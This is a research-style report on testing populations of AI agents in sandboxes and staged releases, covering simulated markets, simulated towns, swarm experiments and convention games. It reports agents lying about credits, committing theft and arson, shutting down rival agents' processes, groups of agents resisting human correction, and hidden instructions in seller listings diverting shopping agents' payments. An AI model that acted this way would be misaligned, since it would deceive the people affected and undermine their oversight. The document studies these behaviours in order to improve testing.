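# Sandboxes and Staged Deployment for Studying Populations of AI Agents

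## Why test a population of agents and not only each agent?

Groups of AI agents need their own tests because agents that each behave acceptably can still produce a bad result together. An agent is an AI system that uses tools over many steps to pursue a goal, such as booking travel, writing software or negotiating a price. Sandboxes and staged deployment are two ways to learn how large groups of agents behave before they are in general use. A sandbox is a closed setting in which agents can act without effects outside it. In staged deployment, developers release agents to real use in steps, where each step is wider than the last and depends on the results of the one before. Developers already use both methods for single agents.

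Suppose a shopping agent asks several sellers for offers and accepts the first one that fits the request. This habit does little harm to a single buyer, and a test of that agent would show a completed purchase at a fair price. But if most buyers use such agents, a seller who answers in one second beats a seller who answers in five with a better product, so sellers have reason to spend on speed instead of quality. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) found the habit in every model it tested. The sellers in its simulated market did not adapt over time, so the shift in spending from quality to speed is an inference from that result.

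### Agents, populations and sandboxes

An agent differs from a chatbot in that it runs in a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes the loop in three steps. A language model plans how to make progress, the surrounding software carries out an action such as a web request or a file edit, and the outcome goes back to the model, which plans again. The loop lets the system change course when something fails, and it also lets one agent's action become the next agent's input.

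An agent population is a set of many agents, often with different owners, that affect one another directly or through shared resources. Ownership determines who can intervene when something goes wrong. A company that runs every agent in a system can halt them all. Reid and colleagues contrast this with two other settings. On shared platforms, several organisations deploy agents under agreed rules, and none can act on the whole system alone. On the open internet, no central authority governs the agents, and failures appear at the scale of the population.

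The word "sandbox" has three common uses. Security engineers use it for a sealed computer environment, where an agent runs real code on a machine with blocked or filtered connections to the outside. Researchers who study markets or societies use it for a simulated world, where software simulates a shopping platform, a town or a social network. Regulators use it for a supervised scheme for testing a firm's new product, as in the European Union's AI Act. Such a scheme can involve real customers, which makes it closer to a live trial. Here "sandbox" means a sealed computer environment, a simulated world, or both at once.

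Staged deployment uses stage gates and rollbacks, which an ordinary gradual launch may lack. A stage gate is a condition, set in advance, that must be met before the next stage opens. A rollback returns the agents to an earlier, narrower stage or withdraws them altogether.

### Why good agents can make a bad group

One reason is that copies of a model act alike. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment. Each could open a separate line of work in the shared code and choose a name for it, and 18 of them chose "mvp-game-loop". The name is sensible, and no test of a single agent would flag it. Uniformity does more damage when the agents all make the same risky bet or claim the same scarce resource, because an error that would have stayed isolated occurs everywhere at once. Anthropic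 expects agents in real use to vary more than this, since they will have different histories and underlying models, but still to resemble one another more than people do.

Groups can also fail to use what their members know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four favoured the wrong option, while facts each known to only one agent pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. For most models, groups of the same model that had to pool the facts by discussion reached the right answer in only 17 to 36 per cent of 400 episodes, though Mythos 5 groups did so in about 85 per cent. The model and the total evidence were the same in both conditions, so the loss came from the discussion, and testing each agent alone would not have revealed it.

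*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) bases the general argument on how agents interact. An agent that would never spread a falsehood by itself can pass one on because its neighbours have already accepted it, and its message then becomes evidence for the next agent. The cause lies partly in rules that designers choose, such as who sees which messages, who moves first and what each agent remembers. A population test can therefore point to a repair, such as a different turn order, that nobody would find by examining each agent separately.

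*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Will Anderson, 2026) argues that many safety properties of individual agents don't carry over to groups. It cites work by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond in which agents that each accept human correction resist it as a group. Few developers test groups of agents, however. Anderson looked for such tests in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Apart from some basic tests of group capability for Anthropic's Opus 5, the only one Anderson found was Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between agents that run vending businesses.

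### From closed simulation to full release

The available settings form a range. At one end nothing is real except the agents; at the other, everything is.

| Setting | What is real | What the operators still control |
|---|---|---|
| Closed simulation | The agents | Everything else; they can stop, reset and repeat a run |
| Sandbox with some real inputs | The agents, plus for example live prices or recorded customer requests | What leaves the sandbox |
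| Small live trial | Agents, people, money and goods | Who takes part, how much anyone can lose, when the trial ends |
| Staged release | Everything, for part of the public | Who gets the agents next, and whether to roll back |
| Full release | Everything | Repairs after the event |

Realism is worth some loss of control over harm because an artificial setting can itself affect the results. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that a benchmark score reflects both the ability under test and quirks of the test environment, and they recommend long tasks in real settings as a supplement. The worst outcome in a closed simulation is a wasted run, but people can lose money in a live trial, and the market can't be restored to its earlier state after full release.

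Researchers also lose control over the comparison when they move from a simulation to a partial release. They can rerun a simulation with one rule changed and attribute the difference to that rule. In a partial release, other people's agents still affect people who don't have one, a problem called interference, so comparing people with and without agents no longer cleanly shows what the agents did.

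The order in the table is also less strict than it looks. A live trial with fifty participants has real people and real money, but a simulation with a thousand agents may be closer in size to the eventual market. Which is the better guide depends on what drives the behaviour being studied.

### Four ways in which scale can matter

A scale effect is a population behaviour that depends on the number of agents, their density, how long they run or the load they put on shared resources.

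When Anthropic set swarms of agents to build a text-based fantasy game over 12 hours, the effect of swarm size depended on the model. Agents submitted finished work as pull requests, which are proposals to merge code into the common version. As swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents, the share of pull requests that were merged fell, steeply so for two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. At 80 agents, these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests and closed few of them, because the proposals often conflicted and the agents then abandoned them. Newer models merged most of their work, though Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by avoiding one another's files.

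Density is the share of participants in a setting who are agents or are represented by agents. Today a shopping agent usually deals with a website built for people. When the seller also has an agent, the two can discuss product options that the website never listed, at almost no cost. Bansal and colleagues built their simulated market to study that situation. Deals between agents can become common suddenly because their share grows with the square of density. If a share *p* of buyers and the same share of sellers use agents, and buyers and sellers meet at random, then *p*² of their deals have an agent on both sides. That is 1 deal in 100 at a density of 10 per cent, 25 in 100 at 50 per cent, and 81 in 100 at 90 per cent. An early trial could therefore run smoothly for months while containing very few of the deals that will later dominate.

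Some groups of agents take hours to settle, so a short test can miss the outcome. Anthropic told three copies of one model to rewrite the same server software, each in a different programming language, without telling them about each other. The agents mistook each other's work for sabotage and retaliated by shutting down rival processes and locking rival accounts. Over four hours and 120 episodes per model, most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours, while dozens of runs with the two older models never settled. In some Mythos runs, one agent first won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce, which a tester who stopped the run early would have missed.

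The last of the four is load on shared resources. Anthropic had agents manage queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117. Retrying after a refusal is reasonable for an agent that has the queue to itself.

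These effects often occur together, since more agents usually bring more load, but an experimenter can separate them by adding capacity while keeping the number of agents the same. If that fixes the problem, load was the cause. Otherwise the cause is something else, perhaps how the agents divide their work.

### How the research aim took shape

Martín Soto's *The need for multi-agent experiments* (2024) made an early and explicit case for experiments that approximate the deployment of many AI systems across a society. Soto divides AI's effect on society into two steps. First, people introduce agents with certain properties into certain positions. Then those agents interact with each other and with everything else. Alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had mostly dealt with the first step.

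Soto accepts that the properties of individual agents are the natural place to start. His case for studying populations as well rests on three conditions: no single AI system quickly outgrows all others, individual agents are reasonably well aligned, and intelligent agents do not solve their coordination problems unaided. The third is the most open to dispute. He estimated a 65 per cent chance that capable agents, each faithful to its owner, would not automatically avoid catastrophic conflict. Anthropic's later experiments partly support both sides. Mythos 5 did far better than the other models in the group decisions, and 98 per cent of its runs in the conflict over the server software ended in a truce, so some coordination problems may fade as models improve. But some of those truces came only after a lockout, and researchers needed group experiments to discover the improvement.

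Soto proposes experiments in which researchers vary one feature of the agents or their environment and measure the welfare of the whole simulated society. They might test whether letting agents make binding promises helps, or whether a change that is good when every agent adopts it is still good when only a minority does. Mathematical theory can answer some of these questions, but Soto expects important dynamics to appear only in large, detailed settings. He cites war games and epidemic models as precedents.

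Soto also saw the main difficulty, which is that making experiments more realistic can make them less safe. Some features of the real world, such as the internet, are hard to imitate, and the obvious remedy of connecting the experiment to the real thing could be dangerous with sufficiently capable agents. He described a spectrum from sealed experiments, through experiments with a few outside connections, to free deployment. The conflict may be less severe if fast agents deal with each other far more often than with the slower world around them, because a simulation would then need to supply less of that world. He remained worried that lessons from short, simple experiments would not transfer to a long and complicated reality, and thought that some of the assumptions behind any transfer might remain untestable.

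By 2026 funders had taken up the aim. On 11 June the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems, published *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*; the last of these partners is a British government research agency. The call offers grants of up to $1 million each, with awards due in autumn 2026. The foundation's *Guidance on Research Areas* puts testbeds first, on the ground that without realistic and repeatable environments nobody can properly compare progress on anything else. In *Sandboxes and Testbeds* it lists five requirements:

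- Scalable: the environment holds a realistic number of agents, with a suitable variety of tools and knowledge.
- High-fidelity: it captures how the most advanced agents behave, and does not replace them with coarse abstractions.
- Externally valid: researchers can state the deployment conditions under which a conclusion from the simulation deserves trust, and those under which it does not.
- Safe and secure: they can study dangerous group behaviour without the risk of uncontrolled deployment.
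- Reproducible: different teams can compare their methods.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the sandbox or trial that produced it. It is the requirement that sandbox experiments cannot meet on their own, because it takes evidence from real use. The foundation therefore also invites work that uses deployment data to design and check environments.

Scale and fidelity are also hard to combine because running a thousand copies of a leading model for days is expensive. The foundation suggests substituting smaller models trained to imitate the large ones. That could work, but in Anthropic's game-building swarms, models from the same company, a generation or so apart, differed sharply in how well they coped with 80 agents. A substitute would therefore have to match the original's behavior in a large group as well as its abilities when working alone.

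## What can a sandbox show about a population?

How researchers build a sandbox affects what they can learn from it, because choices that look like technical details can change the outcome. Every population sandbox has agents with some form of memory, a world with rules, channels for messages, a scheduler that sets when each agent acts, and a log.

### How a population sandbox works

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Before each action, the sandbox software writes a prompt containing the agent's identity, what has happened and what the agent can do. An agent's memory is therefore whatever the software stores and puts back into that prompt. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated towns where each agent has an automatic record of events, a diary it writes itself, and a file on its relations with the other agents. Memory limits what a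 population can do. If the software includes only an agent's last five encounters in the prompt, the agent cannot retaliate for anything earlier.

The world consists of places, goods, prices, and rules for what happens when an agent acts. The software enforces some rules, so agents cannot break them. In the simulated towns, for example, an agent can vote only in the town hall. Other rules exist only as text. Theft is illegal under the prompt's rules, but every agent has a working tool for stealing. Builders therefore decide in advance which kinds of misconduct a population can show.

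Message channels determine which agents can contact which others, and who else can read their messages. In Magentic Marketplace, the simulated market of Bansal and colleagues, customers' agents search for businesses and message them, while businesses' agents can only reply. This resembles most shopping today, but it leaves out markets in which sellers' agents seek out customers.

The scheduler can let all agents act at once on the same view of the world, which requires a rule for when two agents claim the same thing. It can also let them act one at a time, or give each agent its own clock. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) takes the last approach. Its agents log in at random times, and activity settles during a warm-up period before the experiment begins. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?* (2026), a study of simulated email traffic,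 the realism of the whole network depends on two choices, when agents act and what information they act on.

A useful log records what happened in the world as well as what agents wrote about it. Akkil and colleagues had a language model search their logs for deception, and in one town it flagged 28 actions. The researchers checked these against records of payments, votes and other events. They confirmed 12, rejected 7 and could not check 9. Some of the rejected flags concerned agents who had truthfully reported a theft or a fire. The researchers also checked whether offers to buy votes led to trades. Agents in another town made about 25 explicit offers, but the researchers could confirm only two completed trades across all five towns.

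Published studies often leave out details that another team would need to reproduce them. In *ODD+LLM*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) reviewed 28 simulations to see whether an outsider could rebuild each one from the paper and its linked files. The outsider would have to guess, at least partly, on 77 per cent of the points about how the software builds prompts and turns the model's answers into actions. No paper fully specified its main call to the model. One person did all the scoring, so the percentage is rough, but even a much lower figure would make many results hard to reproduce.

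### How the order of turns can change the result

*Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (Huberman and Glance, 1993) gave a clear demonstration using simple programs instead of language models. Players on a grid of 99 by 99 squares each played a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In this game, a player always scores higher by defecting, but both players score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. Players then copied the highest scorer nearby. The grid started with a single defector at the centre.

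Cooperators and defectors survived side by side in shifting patterns when all players updated at once, but with the same game, grid and starting position, everyone was defecting within about a hundred generations when players updated one at a time. Huberman and Glance argued that the one-at-a-time version was the better guide to real societies, because people and animals rarely all act at the same moment. But they also found that when those players acted on out-of-date scores, longer delays let more cooperation survive. A realistic scheduler therefore needs realistic delays too.

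According to a later review, *Evolutionary game theory* (2009), update order matters mostly in one region of possible games, which includes the game Huberman and Glance chose. In other games, the two methods give almost identical results.

The order in which language models speak can matter because each message becomes part of what the next agent reads. *Physics of Agents* (2026) explains that with simultaneous updates, every agent reads the previous round's messages, whereas with one-at-a-time updates, a late agent also reads what others have just written. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) tested the effect of speaking order in debates between one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one, using ten combinations of models and 798 multiple-choice questions. The experiment changed only whether the stronger model spoke first or last. When the stronger model spoke last, it had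 much less influence on the final majority answer, and the group answered fewer questions correctly.

Speaking first is not always an advantage. In the simulated group-travel meetings of *AI Tour Meeting* (2026), speaking order made no significant difference when the participants wanted similar things. When their wishes conflicted, the group accepted more proposals from the second and third speakers, perhaps because they had already heard what the others disliked. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested all six orders of three debaters. Order affected the attitudes they expressed early in the debate, but the differences had largely disappeared by the closing remarks. Testing only one order would not have revealed these effects.

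Simultaneous turns avoid the question of who goes first, but they need a rule for conflicts. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared five such rules using scripted agents. In one task, six agents had to pass through a doorway. When the software rejected every agent that tried to enter a contested square, 31 per cent reached their goals by the end, compared with 90 per cent when it picked one of them at random to move. Both rules make the agents' final positions independent of the order in which their requests arrive, so a builder who checked only for that kind of fairness would have had no reason to prefer either.

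Other details can matter more than turn order. Downes and colleagues rebuilt a game in which 24 agents meet in pairs and earn points for choosing the same letter, M or Q. In their baseline, they prompted the model to predict a player's choice as an outside observer, and 7 of 20 runs settled on M. When they addressed the model as the player instead, all 20 runs settled on M, about three times as fast. Changing how the software paired the agents made no difference they could distinguish from chance, though 20 runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

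### What a large population costs

Suppose 1,000 agents each take 50 actions a day, and each action uses 10,000 tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Together they take 50,000 actions and use 500 million tokens a day.

Providers charge more for a token that the model writes than for one that it reads, and prices vary widely between models. Assume for illustration a price of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written. If 9,500 of the 10,000 tokens are the prompt and 500 are the reply, the daily bill is

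475 × $3 + 25 × $15 = $1,800.

A 15-day run then costs $27,000, and 20 repeats cost $540,000. With a model at a tenth of these prices, the repeats would cost $54,000. Fifty actions a day is a modest assumption, since Kade, an agent in Akkil and colleagues' towns, averaged about 120 a day in one town and 275 in another.

As a population grows, the number of possible relationships increases faster than the cost of running the agents. A population of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 45 pairs for 10 agents and 499,500 for 1,000. If each agent takes 50 actions a day, 10 agents take 500 actions, enough for every pair to interact 11 times. A population of 1,000 takes 50,000 actions, which can reach at most about a tenth of the pairs, even if no pair interacts twice. Most pairs of agents in a large sandbox never meet, so the search engine or map that determines which ones do strongly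 influences the outcome.

Researchers must also choose between one large run and many small ones. At the same prices, $27,000 buys one 15-day run with 1,000 agents or a hundred 15-day runs with 10 agents each. The hundred small runs give far better evidence about chance variation, provided that the behaviour being studied does not depend on the number of agents.

### Magentic Marketplace: a simulated market

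Microsoft researchers released Magentic Marketplace as open-source software in October 2025. Bansal and colleagues ran experiments in markets of two sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer and business had its own agent. Customers wanted either a Mexican meal or a contractor's services, and each request named one to three items and one or two features, such as live music or outdoor seating. The customers, businesses and prices were synthetic. The researchers tested nine models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models) and ran each experiment five times.

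They measured success by consumer welfare. For each purchase, the customer's gain is

*U* = *V* × *F* − *P*,

where *V* is what the full request is worth to the customer, *P* is the price paid, and *F* is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. The researchers set *V* at twice the average price of the items. If the items usually cost $20, a complete match bought for $18 gives a gain of 2 × 20 − 18 = $22. A $12 meal at a place without the requested outdoor seating gives a loss of $12. Welfare is the sum of these amounts over all completed purchases. It leaves out what businesses earn, so a change that moved money from businesses to customers would count as an improvement.

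With an ordinary keyword search, the commercial models did better than picking at random among businesses with the right menu or picking the cheapest of them. When agents instead received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible welfare. Much of the lost welfare therefore came from trouble finding the right businesses rather than from dealing with them. One open model, Qwen3-14b, did badly under both kinds of search, partly because it sometimes stopped before paying.

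Welfare fell when the researchers increased the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market. The loss was 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, the least affected model, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on a minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4 per cent with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but its outcomes were no better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that a longer list leads to more conversations with unsuitable businesses, which fill the agent's prompt and make it more likely to accept a poor early offer. They did not test this explanation separately. One test would be to hold back all offers until the last had arrived and see whether the loss disappeared.

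The explanation depends on agents taking early offers. Across models and markets, they chose the first of three offers 60 to 100 per cent of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest business, but the advantage was smaller in one of their results. In the contractor market, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent, a ratio of 4.5.

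They also describe the advantage as one of speed over quality, which is a little more than they measured. In a related test of search position, the three businesses were identical. If the three offers here were identical too, an agent lost nothing by taking the first. Quality is still a concern because in some conditions GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer, and an agent that pays before the other offers arrive cannot notice a better one.

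The researchers also tested whether businesses could mislead customers' agents by adding false credentials, invented popularity, alarming claims about competitors or hidden instructions to some business descriptions. Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost completely, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did, though strong hidden instructions sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o and two of the small open models were much easier to mislead, and hidden instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business. A market's exposure to fraud therefore depends on which models its customers use, and a single average would not show these differences.

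Later work suggests that shopping agents still show order effects. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) found a strong bias towards whichever option came first, and *PriceBench* (2026) requires a model to pass a check for order effects before its choices count as evidence of its preferences. However, a model can favour the top of a list without favouring the quickest reply, or the reverse. In Magentic Marketplace, the leading models chose almost evenly among search positions but still took the first offer they received.

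### Emergence World: simulated towns over 15 days

Magentic Marketplace simulated a static market, while Emergence World followed a population for 15 days. The company Emergence AI built the platform, ran the study and published it in 2026. It created five towns of ten agents each, all with the same roles, rules and starting resources. Each town had more than 40 places to visit and more than 120 tools. Agents constantly lost energy and died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, which they could earn by persuading others to reward their achievements. Agents could change their town's rules if 70 per cent agreed. The towns received live weather and news and had limited internet access, so in this report's terms they were a sandbox with some real inputs.

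Four towns each ran on a single model: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini. The fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. Akkil and colleagues chose these models partly for their low cost, so the results don't rank the companies' best models. The crime counts below cover punches, thefts and arson, and come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's web account of the study. The other figures come from Akkil and colleagues' paper.

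| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | New constitutional articles | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 32 | 18 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 12 | 5 |
| Grok | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | 15 | 12 |

The Claude town had no crimes and the most confirmed deceptions. Typically, an agent asked others for a credit, claiming to have none left, when the ledger showed that it had some. The count overstates the number of separate lies, because a claim sent to five agents counts five times. Even so, a study that measured only crime would have rated this town the safest and missed the deceptions. The town's politics also looked healthier by the number of votes (332 on 58 proposals) than by how they were split (98 per cent in favour).

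Akkil and colleagues use results from the mixed town to support their most important claim, that safety is partly a property of the group. Crimes made up 4.6 per cent of Grok agents' actions in the all-Grok town but 0.4 per cent in the mixed one. The share fell from 5.3 to 4.2 per cent for Gemini agents and rose from zero to 0.04 per cent for Claude agents. Akkil and colleagues attribute these shifts to the influence of the surrounding population.

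That is plausible, but the agents' roles could also explain the difference. In the all-Grok town, the violence began between the intelligence specialist and the conflict mediator, whose instructions encourage physical confrontation. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent was the mediator, so the Grok agents may have been calmer partly because none of them had that role. Rotating the models through the roles over several runs would separate the two explanations.

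The only crimes by Claude agents in the mixed town came from one quarrel. Kade, a Claude agent, threatened a Gemini agent and stole from it twice after that agent had burned down Kade's home and the library. Kade committed these three crimes in 4,122 actions, and none in 1,826 actions in the Claude town. At the mixed-town rate, Kade would be expected to commit 1.3 crimes in the Claude town, and would commit none by chance about one time in four. The other nine agents in the Claude town also committed no crimes, which strengthens the contrast, but nobody there burned down an agent's home. Emergence AI suggests that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers, but this episode looks more like retaliation.

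Crime in the mixed town may also have levelled off simply because few agents were left to commit it. Akkil and colleagues mention saturation or growing restraint as possible causes, but the company's web account places the plateau when seven of the ten agents had died.

Emergence AI ran each configuration "several times" but reports figures from only one representative run of each. It describes the overall pattern as consistent across runs but makes no causal claims about the models. For the mixed town, the web account gives 352 crimes, while the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The company also designed the indicators, chose the representative runs and labelled the outcomes, and it ends its web account by arguing that future AI systems need formally verified safety architectures. These limitations don't show that the findings are wrong, and the company has released prompts and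 logs that others can check. An independent repeat with many runs per town would be more useful than further analysis of the same five runs.

### Possibility, cause and comparison

One run is enough to prove that a behaviour is possible. The Claude town shows that a population can obey every rule against violence and theft and still deceive its members about money. But researchers need to check that the behaviour comes from the agents and not the software. Chen and colleagues found that an older version of their program let too many agents use an object in all 72 cases where demand exceeded capacity. Someone who read only the results could have mistaken this bug for the agents failing to cooperate.

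Failing to see a behaviour proves much less than seeing it. If a behaviour occurs in 45 per cent of runs, a researcher who does five runs still has about a one in twenty chance of missing it (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). A researcher who does 20 runs has the same chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 14 per cent of runs. A study of either size can easily miss a rare disaster.

Researchers can identify a cause by changing one factor and repeating the run often enough to rule out chance. Xu and colleagues did this by varying speaking order, and Downes and colleagues by varying a single instruction. The sample size is the number of independent runs, not the number of agents. One punch in a simulated town can set off ten more, so ten agents in one town are much closer to one observation than to ten. The published figures from Emergence World therefore amount to one observation per condition.

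A cause found in this way may also depend on the rest of the set-up. Downes and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye and colleagues in which changing the layout of an agent's personal description between prose, a list and a table shifted the rate of cooperation by 76 percentage points with one model and by about one point with another. It is therefore risky to name a cause without naming the model.

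Comparing two designs is often the most practical use of a sandbox. The simulation only has to rank the designs correctly, not predict how many agents will get through a doorway or how much customers will save, and errors that affect both designs equally cancel out. But someone has to decide what "better" means. In Chen and colleagues' doorway task, 4 per cent of agents were stuck for long periods when they moved one after another, compared with 7 per cent when they used random tickets. But random tickets got all six agents to their goals in 62.5 per cent of episodes, compared with 50 per cent for the other rule. Which rule is better depends on whether long waits or unfinished groups do more harm.

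### Why a sandbox result is not a frequency

How often a behaviour occurs in the world depends on how often each kind of situation arises and how often agents show the behaviour in it. If situation *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of all cases and the behaviour occurs there at a rate *rᵢ*, the overall frequency is the sum of *wᵢrᵢ* over all situations. A sandbox can estimate *rᵢ* for the situations its builders included, but not *wᵢ*, because the builders chose how often each situation appears in the sandbox.

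An agent in a sandbox might accept the first offer 90 per cent of the time when offers arrive one by one, and 10 per cent of the time when they arrive together. If offers arrive one by one in 20 per cent of real purchases, the overall acceptance rate is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26 per cent. If they arrive one by one in 80 per cent of purchases, the same sandbox result implies an overall rate of 74 per cent.

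Sandbox builders who want to learn whether a behaviour is possible often make it likely on purpose. Emergence AI gave every agent tools for theft and arson, made energy scarce, and told agents that asserting dominance physically would raise their influence, though it also told them that violence was criminal. Agents in the Gemini town committed 683 crimes in 15 days, about 45 a day, but Gemini agents in an office would have different tools and needs, so this rate does not predict how they would behave there.

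The size of a cause's effect, or of one design's advantage over another, also depends on the mix of situations. In Chen and colleagues' crowded doorway, random tickets raised completion by 59 percentage points. The researchers also examined recordings of 30 runs with language-model agents. In the steps they could reconstruct, no two agents made valid claims to the same square, so all five rules gave identical positions and the better rule had no advantage. A sandbox cannot show how crowded real settings will be.

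Rates measured in a sandbox can be wrong when agents stand in for people, which is one of several threats to external validity. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) matched agent groups to 100 human groups that had discussed the same logic puzzle, and gave each agent one participant's initial answer. In one comparison, the agent groups reached full agreement 34 percentage points more often than the human groups, and the gap was 44 points when the models used extended reasoning. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, whereas the agents almost always did.

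## Do results from few agents hold for many?

Results from a small group of agents sometimes hold for a large one, but a single small test can't show whether they will. In some experiments, groups of a few dozen agents can end up with either of two outcomes, while groups of several thousand always end up with the same one. In another, at a certain share of dishonest agents, a simulated market of 100 traders usually survives but one of 2,000 usually collapses. Physicists call a result a finite-size effect if it arises because the tested population is small and fades or changes as the population grows. Much of the evidence on such effects in AI agents comes from one simple game that takes little enough compute to run at many population sizes.

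### The naming game

In the naming game, agents try to use the same word as their partners without a leader or any view of the whole group. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, ran it as follows:

1. The software picks two agents at random and offers both of them the same two words.
2. Each agent chooses a word without knowing the other's choice.
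3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If not, both lose 50.
4. Each agent's memory records the two words and the result. It holds only the last five encounters, so older ones drop out.
5. The software picks another pair. The game ends when at least 98 per cent of recent encounters have matched, or after 1,000 rounds, each with as many encounters as there are agents.

Neither word earns a higher reward, and the agents have no instruction to reach general agreement, but a convention still spreads. An agent that has met the word "J" in four of its last five encounters can reasonably expect "J" from its next partner, so it picks "J" itself. That partner then remembers one more "J", so a small lead tends to grow.

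Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli showed in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025) that groups of language-model agents settle on a shared word. They also found that a group can favour one of two words even when its members, tested alone, favour neither.

This is possible because a test of a lone agent usually covers only its first move, when its memory is empty. With two words and up to five remembered encounters, an agent can have 1,365 different memories, and its preference may differ between them. Suppose an agent is equally likely to start with either word. After a mismatch, it switches to its partner's word 60 per cent of the time if that word is "A", but only 40 per cent if it is "B". A test of its first move would find no bias, but each mismatch would still push the group slightly towards "A".

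### How group size changes the outcome

Flint and colleagues measured how this collective bias depends on the number of agents. They used four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, a Qwen model) and eleven pairs of words, many of them socially sensitive, such as "man" and "woman". Calling a model for every move would have been too expensive in large groups, so they recorded each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory and had simulated agents draw their moves from these probabilities. Runs with recorded probabilities agreed closely with runs that called the models directly.

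Playing the game in groups of 24 changed the agents' preferences in three ways. Groups of Llama and GPT-4o agents strengthened an existing preference for "Mexican" over "American". They developed a preference for "African" over "White" although single agents had none. They also came to prefer "gay" over "straight" although single agents leaned the other way. Which word a group came to prefer could depend on the model. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups converged on "her", and Llama and GPT-4o groups on "his", despite nearly identical preferences in single agents.

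Larger groups settled on the same word of a pair more reliably. When GPT-4o agents chose between "African" and "White", they settled on "African" in 62.6 per cent of runs at the smallest of four group sizes, and in 72.0, 98.1 and 100 per cent as the group grew. The size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Two Llama agents were enough for "short" and "tall", while Qwen groups could still settle on either "Black" or "White" until they had about 10,000 members.

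Group size could also reverse the bias. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", and the preference flipped only in groups of six or more. A test with four agents would have predicted the wrong winner for a large group.

Chance explains much of the difference between small and large groups. Suppose each agent independently picks "A" with probability 0.52. "A" wins a majority about 58 per cent of the time in a group of 25, about 98 per cent of the time in a group of 2,501, and almost always in a group of 10,001. These figures don't apply directly to the naming game, because its agents influence one another, but random variation matters less in large groups there too, for the same reason. A few early coincidences can fill every agent's memory with one word in a small group, but they mostly cancel out in a large one, so the result depends on any slight but consistent tendency in how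 agents respond to their memories.

Groups of intermediate size can be the slowest to test. Some runs with these groups settled quickly by chance, while others stayed mixed for a long time.

To calculate what happens in very large groups, Flint and colleagues used a mean-field model, which replaces individual encounters with the population average. Let *xₖ* be the share of agents with memory *k*, and let *Pₖ*(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The share changes over time as

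d*xₖ*/d*t* = −*xₖ* + Σᵢ Σⱼ *xᵢxⱼPₖ*(*i*, *j*).

The minus term counts agents that leave memory *k* when they have a new encounter. The sum counts agents that arrive at it, where *xᵢxⱼ* is the share of encounters that pair an agent with memory *i* and one with memory *j* in a large, well-mixed group. The group is in balance when the two terms are equal for every memory.

The group is in balance when everyone uses the first word or everyone uses the second. Either state is stable if the group returns to it after a small disturbance. For most combinations of language model and words, either only consensus on the favoured word is stable, or both are stable and the starting position leads to the favoured one. The exceptions include large Llama groups, which often failed to agree on "less" or "more". In the calculation, neither consensus is stable in that case, which accounts for the failure.

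So in this game, large groups are easier to predict than small ones if the researcher knows how agents respond to every memory. But each population consisted of copies of one model, any two agents could meet, and the agents had only two words to choose from. The models are also much less capable than today's leading ones.

### Majority-following and the critical group size

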